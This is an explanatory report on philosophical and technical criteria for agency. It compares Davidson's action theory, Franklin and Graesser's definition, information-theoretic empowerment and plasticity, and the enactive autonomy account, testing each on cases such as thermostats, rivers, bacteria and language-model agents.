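# When Artificial Systems That Act and Learn Over Long Periods Count as Agents

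## What is being asked when a machine is called an agent

An agent is a system that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers have studied agency mainly in human beings, some biologists extend the word to animals and single cells, and computer scientists use it for the programs and robots they build. These groups disagree about what a system must have or do to count as an agent. People now run software for weeks at a time while it keeps notes on its own work or changes as a result of what it does. The disagreement therefore matters in practice, because such software counts as an agent under some definitions but not others.

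### The textbook sense and the philosophical sense

The usual starting point in computer science is a university textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995). Its definition, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) reproduce it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, covers "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors. A sensor is whatever brings information in, such as a camera or a stream of incoming data. An effector is whatever carries the output into the world, such as a motor or a payment order. (Later versions of the definition have "actuators" in place of "effectors", with no change of sense.)

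This definition is very wide. In *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides drawn from the textbook, Roli lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. The words "can be viewed as" widen it further, because whoever describes the system decides what counts as a sensor. The width suits Russell and Norvig because they use the notion to organise the design of systems, which depends little on a sharp line between agents and everything else. They are interested in how well an agent performs, and they define a rational agent as one that does the right thing, which as a first approximation means the action that will make it most successful.

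Philosophers draw the line between what a system does and what merely happens to it. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, gives the example of a woman who raises her hand to greet someone. If a magnetic pulse applied to her brain makes the hand go up, the movement may look the same, but she has done nothing. Wong adds that philosophers normally ask which behaviours are actions and take it for granted that the person is an agent, because they write about healthy adults. Nobody can take that for granted with a machine, so the first question is whether it can act at all. Wong complains that the textbook assumes an answer. The complaint is fair as philosophy, though it doesn't undermine the textbook as engineering. When a technical paper describes a program as an agent, then, the description leaves open whether the program does anything in the philosopher's sense.

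Ordinary speech does little to distinguish agents from other causes. Alvarez and Hyman, in *Agents and their actions*, observe that people talk of beavers building dams and equally of oxygen rusting iron. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, in a very broad sense any causing counts as acting, so agents are nearly everywhere. Wong imagines a sceptic who likewise compares talk of AI doing things to talk of detergent cleaning stains. A useful criterion has to exclude things like detergent but include at least some creatures that cannot explain themselves in words.

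Philosophers and AI researchers have not settled what "agency" means. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a May 2026 symposium that opened by asking whether the two groups mean the same thing by the word. Part of the difficulty is that agency is often associated with moral responsibility, consciousness and intelligence. Calling something an agent does not imply that it is morally responsible. At the symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo linked responsibility to demanding kinds of agency that involve intentions and reasons, while allowing a minimal kind to a wide range of living things. Calling something an agent does not imply that it is conscious either; some philosophers tie agency to subjective experience, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument. Intelligence is also distinct from agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) illustrates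 this with AlphaFold, which identifies protein structures but takes no action beyond prediction, and with a sponge larva, which cannot plan but swims toward light and finds a place on a reef to anchor.

### The standard theory of action

Most philosophers who try to distinguish what someone does from what merely happens begin with Donald Davidson, whose papers from the 1960s and 1970s are collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). His account starts with acting for a reason. Someone who flips a switch for a reason has a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind, such as turning on the light, and believes that flipping the switch is an action of that kind. The attitude may be an ordinary desire, a passing whim or a sense of duty.

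Davidson next claims that this pair of belief and attitude causes the action. He argues that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A driver approaching a turn may have good reason to raise his arm as a signal but raise it to wave at a friend. Davidson holds that a causal connection is what makes a reason the one a person acted on.

The third piece of the theory is that one action can have several descriptions. The man who flips the switch also turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that someone is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. It is intentional under the description "flipping the switch" but not under "alerting the prowler". This leads to the theory's central definition, that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description of what he did under which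 he did it intentionally. In Davidson's example, if I empty my cup on purpose, believing that it holds tea, then spilling the coffee is my action, although I did not spill coffee intentionally. If you jiggle my hand and the coffee spills, the spilling is not my action, because I did nothing intentionally under any description.

Davidson himself found a well-known problem with the theory. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire has caused the very movement that would satisfy it, but he has not acted. So the belief and the desire must cause the movement in the right way, and defenders of the theory must explain what that way is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the most serious and persistent problem facing the theory.

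The important part of Davidson's view for agency over long periods is his account of consequences. A queen moves her hand so that poison runs into the king's ear, and some time later the king dies. Davidson argues that she performed only one act, which can be described as moving her hand or, by way of one of its results, as killing the king. If the movement had caused a separate act of killing, the queen would have caused herself to kill the king, yet the movement was enough by itself to cause his death and left nothing further for her to do. Davidson concludes that "there are no further actions, only further descriptions". The philosopher Joel Feinberg had used the term "accordion effect" for the way descriptions of an act can stretch to include its results or shrink to leave them out. In Davidson's version, the description stretches but the act does not.

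On this theory, agency therefore requires no change in the world that outlasts the action. If the king had taken an antidote and the poison had left no trace, nobody could say that the queen killed him, but she would still have acted, and at the same moment. The event is an action because it was caused by what she wanted and believed.

Neither Davidson's way of counting actions nor Alvin Goldman's makes lasting effects a condition of action. One reason to resist Davidson's count is that it sounds odd to say the queen has finished killing a man who is still alive, and Davidson later revised his own answer to the puzzle of when a killing takes place. Goldman held instead that the intentional act "generates" the others, so that alerting a burglar is an action in its own right. But he too starts from an intentional act, which is still an act even if it generates nothing of note.

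On the standard theory, whether a machine is an agent depends on whether it has beliefs, desires and intentions, and philosophers disagree about what having them requires. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have such attitudes. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe them wherever doing so predicts behaviour successfully, and on that view there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. Most defenders of the theory also require internal states that really represent the world in the right way, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them. The theory also explains little about simple organisms. As Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency*, philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary. Much of the work on rival criteria starts from this problem.

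### Some technical vocabulary

A toy example from the textbook introduces the terms computer scientists use. A robot vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can suck, move left, move right or do nothing. Roli's slides give its behaviour as a table. The robot sucks when its square is dirty, moves right when it is on a clean A, and moves left when it is on a clean B.

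Such a table is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. A policy may instead give a probability for each possible action. It may also depend on everything the robot has sensed and done so far, which helps here because the robot cannot see the other square.

The designer can also add a reward, a number that the robot receives at each step. In this example, the robot gets one point for every square that is clean after its move. If both squares start dirty, the robot starts on A and no new dirt falls, a robot following the table earns 1, 1, 2 and 2 over its first four steps. A robot that does nothing earns 0 each time. Designers often count later rewards for less by using a discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the four rewards count as 1 + 0.9 + 1.62 + 1.458, or about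 4.98, instead of 6.

The matching model of the world is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states, here eight, one for each combination of the robot's position and the condition of each square. For each state and action, it gives the reward and the probabilities of the next state. For instance, sucking might always clean a square, and a clean square might have a one in ten chance of getting dirty again at each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the state came about.

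A table becomes impractical once there are millions of situations, so engineers use a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they are frozen if using the network no longer changes them. A robot with frozen weights that wastes its effort on a rug it cannot clean will respond to the same history in the same way next year. A reinforcement learner changes its policy in response to the rewards that follow its actions, so if it keeps learning, it can come to leave the rug alone. Behaviour can still change a good deal with frozen weights when the policy responds to the history or to notes that the system wrote earlier.

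### Seven test cases

Any proposed criterion needs to be tested against hard cases, and the table below lists the ones that recur in this report. Three of them involve modern AI. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, and often with stored notes, so that its outputs cause actions and it receives the results.

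| Case | What it does | What carries over to later moments |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough | The temperature of the room |
| Payroll program | Works out each month's wages from recorded hours and sends the payments | Payment records; the program stays the same |
| River | Wears away its bed and banks | The shape of the bed, which steers the later flow |
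| Bacterium | Swims toward food and takes it in | Its own body, which the food sustains |
| Language model answering one prompt | Produces a text and stops | Nothing inside the system; its weights are frozen |
| Language-model agent with stored notes | Works through a long task with tools, reading results and writing notes | Notes and altered files; its weights are frozen |
| Reinforcement learner that never stops learning | Acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy without end | New weights, and so a new policy |

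The textbook definition counts the thermostat as an agent, and also the payroll program if we treat the hours as percepts and the payments as actions. The standard theory excludes both, along with the river and, on the usual reading, the bacterium. Whether it includes the language model and the learner depends on the unsettled question of whether they have beliefs and desires. Neither definition takes the last column of the table into account.

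Some newer definitions mention time. Among the seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, one from 1997 by Franklin and Graesser requires an agent to act over time and so as to affect what it senses later, and one from 2023 by Shavit and colleagues refers to working toward goals "over an extended period of time". But running for a long time can hardly be enough to make something an agent, since a river runs for longer than any program and is not an agent.

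Two families of criteria are more definite. The first concerns what a system's actions do over time, such as whether their effects last, return to the system, keep it in existence or teach it something. The second comes from decision theory and concerns whether the system chooses as if it were pursuing the best expected outcome. Effects matter here because the system's choices must fit its prospects of bringing them about, but they need not return to the system.

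Neither family of definitions is easy to apply to a model that answers one prompt and stops, because no effect comes back to it and there is only one choice to examine. If the same model runs for a month with a file of notes, the two families can lead to different verdicts. Someone who judges it by how it chooses may see no reason to change the verdict, since its weights have not changed. Someone who judges it by effects may see a reason, because what the system wrote on Monday alters what it does on Thursday. With a system that never stops learning, the verdict based on how it chooses may change instead. The system keeps learning from the consequences of its actions, but its policy may drift so far that no single goal fits the whole run, even if each day's choices, taken alone, look like the pursuit of one.

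## Actions whose effects come back to the system

A criterion that requires an agent's actions to have "persistent consequences" has to specify which consequences count. It could mean that the effects last in the world, that the system later senses them, or that they change the system itself. Lasting effects in the world are not enough to make something an agent. A river wears away its banks for thousands of years, and a payroll program's payments stay in people's accounts long after the program has stopped, but this doesn't make either of them an agent.

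### Lasting effects and returning effects

A lasting effect is a change in the world that remains after the action that caused it has ended. Some lasting effects, such as a wage payment or a footprint, may have no further connection to the system that acted.

An action's effect returns to a system when it changes what that system later senses, can do or is. In the simplest case, the system senses the effect. A bat calls, hears the echo a fraction of a second later and steers by it. Almost nothing remains of the call after that, so an effect can return without lasting long. Human infants also look for such effects. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes experiments in which babies as young as three months kicked to make a mobile move. They alternated between kicking and lying still and watched what followed in each case, even though the mobile moved less when they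 lay still. Babies also smiled and cooed when an effect depended on what they did, but not when the same effect happened regardless.

Other returning effects change the system itself. The food that a bacterium swims to becomes part of its body, and a reinforcement learner's weights change in response to the results of its actions. Such changes can happen without the system sensing them. A robot's motors wear down a little with every move, whether or not it has a sensor for wear.

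The seven test cases come out differently under each reading.

| Case | Does the effect last in the world? | Does the system sense it later? | Does it change the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, until the room cools | Yes | No, apart from the position of its switch |
| Payroll program | Yes | Not normally | No |
| River | Yes | Only if contact with the bed counts as sensing | Yes, if the bed is part of the river |
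| Bacterium | Yes, it uses up food | Yes | Yes |
| Language model answering one prompt | Only if someone keeps the text or acts on it | No, if the whole answer is one action | No |
| Language-model agent with stored notes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the notes are part of the agent |
| Reinforcement learner that never stops learning | Usually | Yes | Yes |

Nearly every system has lasting effects, so requiring only those excludes little. Requiring that the system sense its effects excludes the payroll program but not the thermostat, and requiring that the effects change the system excludes both. Several entries depend on what counts as a single action or as part of the system. A language model writes its answer a fragment at a time and takes each fragment as input for the next, so if every fragment is an action, effects come back within a single answer. For the agent with notes, the boundary matters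 less. Writing the notes changes the system if they are part of it, and otherwise the agent senses them when it rereads them.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition

The best-known definition to require returning effects comes from a 1996 workshop paper, though later writers often date it to 1997. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted to separate agents from ordinary software, which the textbook definition fails to do. Their own definition describes a system "situated within and a part of an environment" that can sense its surroundings and act on them. The system must do this "over time", it must pursue "its own agenda", and it must act "so as to effect what it senses in the future". ("Effect" here means "affect".)

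The opening clause of Franklin and Graesser's definition makes agency depend on a system's surroundings. They hold that a robot whose only sensors are visual is not an agent in a place without light. They also make the requirement to sense and act stricter by adding that nobody else should have to feed the system its input or interpret and use its output. A language model that waits for a person to type a question, and whose answer does nothing until a person reads it, would have trouble meeting this requirement. The requirement that a system have "its own agenda" is weaker than it sounds, because the agenda may consist of drives that evolved or goals that a designer built in.

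"Over time" means that the system acts continually over some period. A payroll program runs once and then, as Franklin and Graesser put it, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. They noted an earlier definition, from researchers at Apple, that required persistence to distinguish agents from subroutines, the small pieces of code that a larger program calls.

The last clause also counts against the payroll program, because paying March's wages does not normally change the hours the program reads in April. A thermostat meets both conditions. It runs all day, and when it turns the heating on, the air warms, which raises its temperature reading and causes it to turn the heating off. Franklin and Graesser accept that their definition makes both a thermostat and a bacterium agents, and remark that strange things happen in extreme cases. They also observe that two programs that do the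 same job can be classified differently. A spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might be.

Franklin and Graesser's definition does not seem to exclude payroll software firmly. When discussing a rival definition from IBM, they ask what to make of a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. A program that never shuts down and follows its own calendar arguably acts over time. If it also works out tax from a running total for the year, then in June it reads a figure that it wrote in May, so its output affects what it senses later. Its agenda comes from a designer, but so does the thermostat's. This slightly altered program seems to satisfy every clause, though its users would not think that anything important had changed. Franklin and Graesser warn that their definition must fail in borderline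 cases, but this case is ordinary office software.

### A proposal from 2025

Language models have revived the problem of separating agents from programs. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. The system must be able to take actions that "meaningfully and persistently alter its environment", in ways that other parts of the system or outside observers can detect. It must plan in several steps to pursue goals that adapt to the environment. It must keep a representation of its environment's state that persists between interactions and influences its decisions. Bent offers these requirements as terms for describing AI systems and avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight.

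These requirements exclude simple chatbots, classifiers and any model that treats each input afresh. They presumably also exclude the thermostat, because it does not plan. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, and Bent notes that it stores a map, a cleaning history and the location of its charging station. A language model with tools may qualify if its tools really change something, it keeps a clear representation of the state of things and it pursues goals. Bent adds that one system can qualify while another with a similar design does not, because of details in how people build and deploy them.

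Bent's proposal does not specify how long a change must last to be persistent, or for whom it must be meaningful. Bent also excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not one of the three requirements. Bent describes the vacuum cleaner as unable to improve with experience too.

More fundamentally, Bent's wording, unlike Franklin and Graesser's, does not require an action's effects to come back to the system, so an outside observer may be the only one to notice them. For example, a program might plan parcel deliveries and revise its routes using a record it keeps of the weather. It alters the world, pursues a goal and remembers the state of its environment, but it may never register whether a parcel arrived. The program therefore meets Bent's requirements but not Franklin and Graesser's last clause.

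### Measuring returning effects

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, measure how much a system's actions can affect what it later senses. They treat the path from the system's actions, through the world, to its later sensor readings as a communication channel, and define empowerment as the most information its actions could carry along that channel. They meant the measure as a general-purpose goal that would lead animals and robots to prefer situations that keep their options open, not as a test of agency. It is still the most exact account available of what it means for the effects of a system's actions to come back to it.

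Let A be the action and S the later sensor state. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about S in bits, where the toss of a fair coin has one bit. H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains about S for someone who knows the action. The difference is the information that the action carries about the sensor state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Empowerment is the largest value that I(A; S) can take when one is free to choose the probabilities of the actions.

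Suppose a robot has four actions, each of which reliably leads to a different state, and its sensors can tell the four states apart. If it chooses each action a quarter of the time, H(S) is 2 bits. Knowing the action removes all the uncertainty, so H(S | A) is 0 and empowerment is 2 bits. If the sensors give only two different readings across the four states, empowerment falls to 1 bit. If something resets the world and the robot's sensors to the same state before the next observation, H(S) and empowerment are both 0 whatever the robot does. Unreliable actions also lower empowerment. If a robot has two actions and each produces the other's result one time in ten, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

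Because empowerment is defined as the greatest value possible, a robot that takes the same action every time still has 2 bits of it in the example, since it could have acted differently. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats empowerment as a property of a body in its surroundings, not a score for whatever controls the body. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) extends the measure to people who watch what happens and adjust as they go, but the action probabilities that give the maximum still don't predict what anyone will do.

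In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for a robot on an endless grid. At each step the robot can move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, which gives 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the robot can push. If the robot senses where the box is, its five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, since it can now end up in the same cell with the box in different places. If it does not sense the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere. The box still stays wherever the robot pushes it, but empowerment leaves out this lasting effect because the robot's sensors never register it.

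Klyubin and colleagues deliberately define empowerment to count only effects that the system can sense. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but they argue that if the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly, she will never know she has this control. They also allow the sensor reading to be replaced with the contents of the system's memory. Empowerment then measures how much a system's actions can shape what it later remembers, which is one way to capture effects on the system itself.

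### Last acts and erased acts

An act can be an act even if none of its effects return to the agent. In Davidson's example, a queen moves her hand so that poison runs into the king's ear. Suppose a guard kills her as soon as her hand has moved. The king still dies, so her act has a lasting effect, and she has acted even though nothing comes back to her.

A system can act even when its action has no lasting effects. Suppose an engineer runs a language-model agent on a copy of a company's files. The agent deletes a file, and before it reads anything further, the engineer's software restores everything, including the agent's notes and its record of the session, so the deletion leaves no trace in the world or in the agent. If the agent acts when it deletes a file in an ordinary run, it also acts in this one, because the two runs are the same until the deletion is over.

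Requiring a capacity for an effect, instead of an effect from every act, does not solve the problem if one assesses the capacity at the moment of the act. Franklin and Graesser lean towards requiring a capacity when they explain their last clause, since they write that an agent's current actions "may" affect its later sensing. Empowerment is a capacity by definition. Klyubin and colleagues note that once a predator has eaten an agent, all its actions have the same effect and its empowerment drops to zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, go further and treat vanishing empowerment as equivalent to death. The queen is still alive when she moves her hand, but the guard's sword is already falling and none of her options makes any difference to what she will sense afterwards, so her empowerment reaches zero before she dies.

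Salge and colleagues also define average empowerment, which weights the empowerment in each state of the world by the probability of that state. If a system has 2 bits of empowerment in states with a total probability of 0.9 and none in the rest, its average is 1.8 bits. By this measure the queen remains an agent to the end, so the criterion still works for the last act if we assess the system's capacity across a range of situations.

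Someone still has to choose the range of set-ups to count. If the engineer restores the files and the notes after every action, the software has no empowerment in any state of that set-up. It has some only if one also counts set-ups in which nobody restores anything. Franklin and Graesser could reply that the software is not an agent in this environment, just as the robot is not one in the dark. The same verdict is harder to accept about a person, such as a prisoner whose jailers undo everything she does, and erase her memory of doing it, before she can see the results. She is powerless, but she still acts. The standard theory of action easily accounts for this because, on that theory, whether she acts depends on what caused her movements, not on their results.

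A system's capacity to produce effects that come back to it also cannot show which of its movements are actions. As the queen dies, her hand may twitch and tip the cup again. She had the same capacity both times, but only the earlier movement was an act. The capacity at most helps to identify which systems are agents, and whether a movement is an action must depend on something about how it comes about.

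### Plasticity as the mirror of empowerment

A machine that presses buttons at random and ignores its sensors can have high empowerment. The missing half of the loop is the influence of what a system senses on what it does. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this plasticity. At each step they take the information that the observations so far give about the next action, leaving out whatever the earlier actions already gave, and they add up the results:

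I(O → A) = the sum over steps i of I(observations up to i; action i | earlier actions)

In a draughty room, the weather might make a thermostat read "too cold" or "warm enough" with equal probability at each step, regardless of what came before. Each reading determines what the thermostat does, so its plasticity is 1 bit per step. Cutting the wire from the sensor reduces the thermostat's plasticity to 0. A machine that follows a fixed script also has zero plasticity.

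Abel and colleagues define empowerment with the same kind of sum, but with actions and observations exchanged. In their model, the agent's outputs are the environment's inputs, and vice versa. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's power to influence Bob's play is the same as Bob's susceptibility to her influence.

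The two quantities also compete, because their sum over the same stretch of time cannot exceed a limit set by the number of possible actions and observations. The paper illustrates this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse gets the most new information but has no control over the light. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can learn nothing new from watching it.

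Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, and they leave a full analysis for later work. This condition excludes the original payroll program, as Franklin and Graesser do, because the program's payments depend on the hours it reads but do not affect them. It also excludes a language model that answers one prompt, as long as the whole answer counts as a single action.

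In the vacuum cleaner's two-square world, if no new dirt falls, the robot's starting point and its own moves determine everything it will sense. Its plasticity is then zero, which is odd because it checks for dirt at every step. If clean squares get dirty at random, its plasticity is positive. Abel and colleagues admit that the zero result may seem puzzling, but reply that if the world could not have gone otherwise, the agent has nothing to respond to. They also suggest variants that measure how much observations influence an agent's policy or memory instead of its actions. A variant based on memory avoids the odd result, because a robot that has forgotten part of its past can still learn something from a fully predictable world.

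### The river

Having effects that come back to it is not sufficient to make a system an agent, because a river has such effects too. When a river cuts into its left bank, the bed bends to the left, and the next year's water follows the bend. The effect lasts and comes back to the river, and if the bed is part of the river, the effect also changes the river itself.

Franklin and Graesser can exclude a river only by arguing that it does not sense anything or that it has no agenda. The phrase "over time" and the clause about later sensing do not rule it out. The argument about sensing is weak on its own. In many thermostats the sensor is a strip of metal that bends as the temperature changes. If that bending counts as sensing, it is hard to explain why the way a gravel bank turns the water aside does not.

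Empowerment does not by itself exclude the river either. Salge and colleagues point out that calculating it requires a clear interface between agent and world, and an observer can supply one for the river. Let the action be the bank that the current cuts, left or right, and let the sensor state be the direction in which the bed turns the water next spring. If cutting left reliably leads to a left bend and cutting right to a right bend, the river has 1 bit of empowerment. The river does not choose between banks, but empowerment is calculated as if a system were free to take any of its actions, regardless of how it selects them. An observer who denies that rivers have sensors cannot calculate a value, even zero, and so excludes the river by a decision made before measuring anything.

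The river's plasticity is also above zero as long as rockfalls and floods keep the bed from being fully predictable, because the shape of the bed influences where the water goes. The river therefore satisfies both halves of the condition that Abel and colleagues suggest, and so does its bed. Each quantity for the agent equals the other quantity for the environment, so a system meets the condition exactly when its environment does. If a thermostat is an agent, for example, so is the room. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry, noting that exchanging the labels turns every agent into an environment. The symmetry is harmless in a theory of information exchange, but it is a serious defect in a criterion of agency, because an agent is supposed to act and not merely be acted on.

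One could measure what a system's actual behaviour contributes rather than what it could do if it were free, but this measure can wrongly rank a river above a thermostat. A thermostat that follows a fixed rule has zero empowerment on this measure, because its past readings already determine its actions, so those actions add no information. A river whose turbulence makes its course partly random can score above zero.

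Unlike the river, the thermostat can fail, and neither measure reflects this difference. The thermostat has failed if the room stays colder than the set temperature, but a river that bends left instead of right has not failed at anything. Franklin and Graesser's word "agenda" captures the difference, but the thermostat's standard of success comes from the people who made it and set the dial. Things can also go wrong for the bacterium, even though nobody set a standard for it, because it will starve if it keeps swimming away from food.

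## Actions that keep the system in existence

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists take what they call an enactive approach to agency. They base their theory on cases like the bacterium, whose swimming can fail even though nobody set a standard for it. They hold that a system gets its own standards of success from self-maintenance, which means producing or repairing the conditions it needs to continue existing. A thermostat has no such standards, because a cold room does not harm it.

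Later enactive writers usually start from the definition in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). The paper argues that most earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, rely on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal", which are as hard to apply to an unfamiliar system as "agent" itself. These definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm (a standard by which an action can succeed or fail). The paper turns this idea into three conditions, called individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

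### The three conditions

Individuality means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings without help from an observer. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a pen as a "workplace", but nothing in the objects makes them one thing. The parts of a clock are physically connected, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots are usually in the same position, since bolts hold the parts together and a designer decides what counts as working. They take the idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact's identity depends on the people who recognise it.

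Barandiaran and colleagues support the condition with a regress argument. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, and so on without end. Some agents must therefore be individuals in their own right, and living things, which build and repair their own bodies, are the obvious candidates. But this shows only that some agents don't need an observer to draw their boundaries. A human being, whose own boundary needs no observer, might still draw a robot's boundary, so Barandiaran and colleagues need a further reason to exclude the robot.

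Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Energy use and statistical influence each fail to identify that source in some cases. Energy use distinguishes a cell that pumps ions out through its membrane, supplying the energy itself, from a cell that bursts because water seeps in. But a gliding bird spends almost no energy, because the wind carries it and it steers with slight movements of its wings, yet gliding toward a target is surely something the bird does. A test for statistical influence checks whether changes in the system regularly precede and predict changes around it. This test has trouble distinguishing someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls off it, because after the first fraction of a second gravity and the air move them both in nearly the same way.

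Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker requirement, that the system can change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They call such a change modulation and write it as follows:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other. The equations for S and E are symmetric between system and environment, but the equation for p is not, because in it the system's own state changes some of the conditions during a limited period T. When the diver pushes off, she changes her condition from standing on rock to falling freely, and from then on gravity alone can carry her down. The bird changes the angle of its wings and lets the wind carry it. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that whoever builds the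 model can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable.

Normativity explains why the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease are not actions. The person is an individual and her body is the source of the movements, but the tremors do not respond to any norm of hers. Norms also require the possibility of failure, so planets have none, because a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The norm must also come from the system itself. An engineer who judges a robot's performance against the engineer's own targets does not thereby give the robot norms. Something can also satisfy a system's norms without the system acting. When a mother cat pulls her cold kitten close, the kitten benefits, but the mother is the one acting.

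The condition also distinguishes the queen's act of poisoning from her dying twitch, because the twitch, like the tremor, does not respond to any norm of hers. An appeal to returning effects could not distinguish the two.

### The definition and the bacterium

Barandiaran and colleagues also want to say what kind of system could meet all three conditions. On their full definition, a system is an agent, with respect to a particular way of interacting with its environment, if and only if:

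- it is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that any of them would run down if cut off from the rest, and the network depends on conditions in its environment; and
- it modulates the interaction adaptively, so that the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the network.

They call such a network autonomous, which here does not refer to freedom from human supervision. They also call it precarious, because it lasts only as long as its own activity makes up for decay. A rock is not precarious, because it needs no activity to last.

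A standard example is a bacterium that swims toward higher concentrations of sugar. Its metabolism produces the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals of the metabolism together. Each would fail without the other, which makes the bacterium an individual regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because its metabolism needs it, and a chemical that dissolves its membrane is bad for it. The bacterium swims by rotating its flagella, thin filaments that work like propellers. It turns less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so over time it drifts toward the source. The sugar it absorbs there feeds the metabolism that builds the membrane and the flagella. By swimming, the bacterium therefore changes its interaction with its environment in a way that helps to sustain it.

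A system can follow a gradient without being an agent. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses "active materials", non-living things that propel themselves and sometimes follow gradients and avoid obstacles. Under the 2009 definition, such a material is an agent only if its movement helps sustain a network of processes that would otherwise run down. The bacterium is also a less clear example than it seems, because its steering sometimes depends on how well its metabolism is running and sometimes on a receptor that reacts to a chemical whether or not the cell can use it. Barandiaran and colleagues count the steering that depends on metabolism as agency, but leave open whether reflexes that work independently of the rest of the organism also count.

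The definition excludes a river, whether or not rivers sense things, because its flow depends on rain and slope, and the water would keep running downhill whatever shape the bed took. The definition also excludes a thermostat, because nothing it does to the room repairs or replaces any part of the thermostat.

Time matters more here than in Franklin and Graesser's definition, which only requires a system to run over some period. A network of processes exists only while the processes go on, so a snapshot of a bacterium would show a dead organisation. Regulation also requires time between a disturbance and the harm it would do, so that the system can respond. Following Di Paolo's earlier work, Barandiaran and colleagues describe an action as an event with four phases: the system senses that things are getting worse, its response starts, the trend reverses and the response switches off.

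A system can depend on its position in space without having access to it. A bacterium swimming through a region with more sugar in some places than in others registers only a series of sugar concentrations, even though an observer can see where it is. Honeybees may return to the hive by moving so that they see a remembered sequence of views again, and some insects, birds and mammals also use distances. Barandiaran and colleagues treat these additional spatial abilities as growth in agency itself, although they describe this part of their account as less rigorous than the rest.

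### Actions that do nothing for survival

People often act in ways that harm their chances of survival. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause, and her refusal is plainly an action. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that norms need not be biological. Their definition covers processes of any kind, so a network of habits or a social identity can also sustain itself through what a person does. If the striker ate, she would keep her body going but stop being the campaigner she was. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) applies the same idea of organised autonomy to everything from protocells, the simplest cell-like systems, to human beings. But almost any consistent behaviour helps to maintain some pattern, so the definition excludes very little unless one can show, independently of the behaviour, that there is a network which would decay without that behaviour.

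Read strictly, the definition also excludes actions that fail, because it counts a modulation as adaptive only if it helps to maintain the system. A mutant bacterium that detects food and always swims away from it seems to act badly, but under this definition it is not an agent at all with respect to food. Barandiaran and colleagues also give a shorter definition, which only requires the system to be capable of adaptive regulation. This includes an ordinary bacterium that sometimes swims the wrong way, but still not the mutant. The mutant may still be an agent in other interactions with its surroundings, such as pumping out ions.

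### Measuring what information contributes to survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure how much a system's information about its surroundings helps it stay in existence. They scramble that information, leave everything else unchanged, and see how much worse the system does at staying in existence. They call the information that helps the system stay in existence semantic information.

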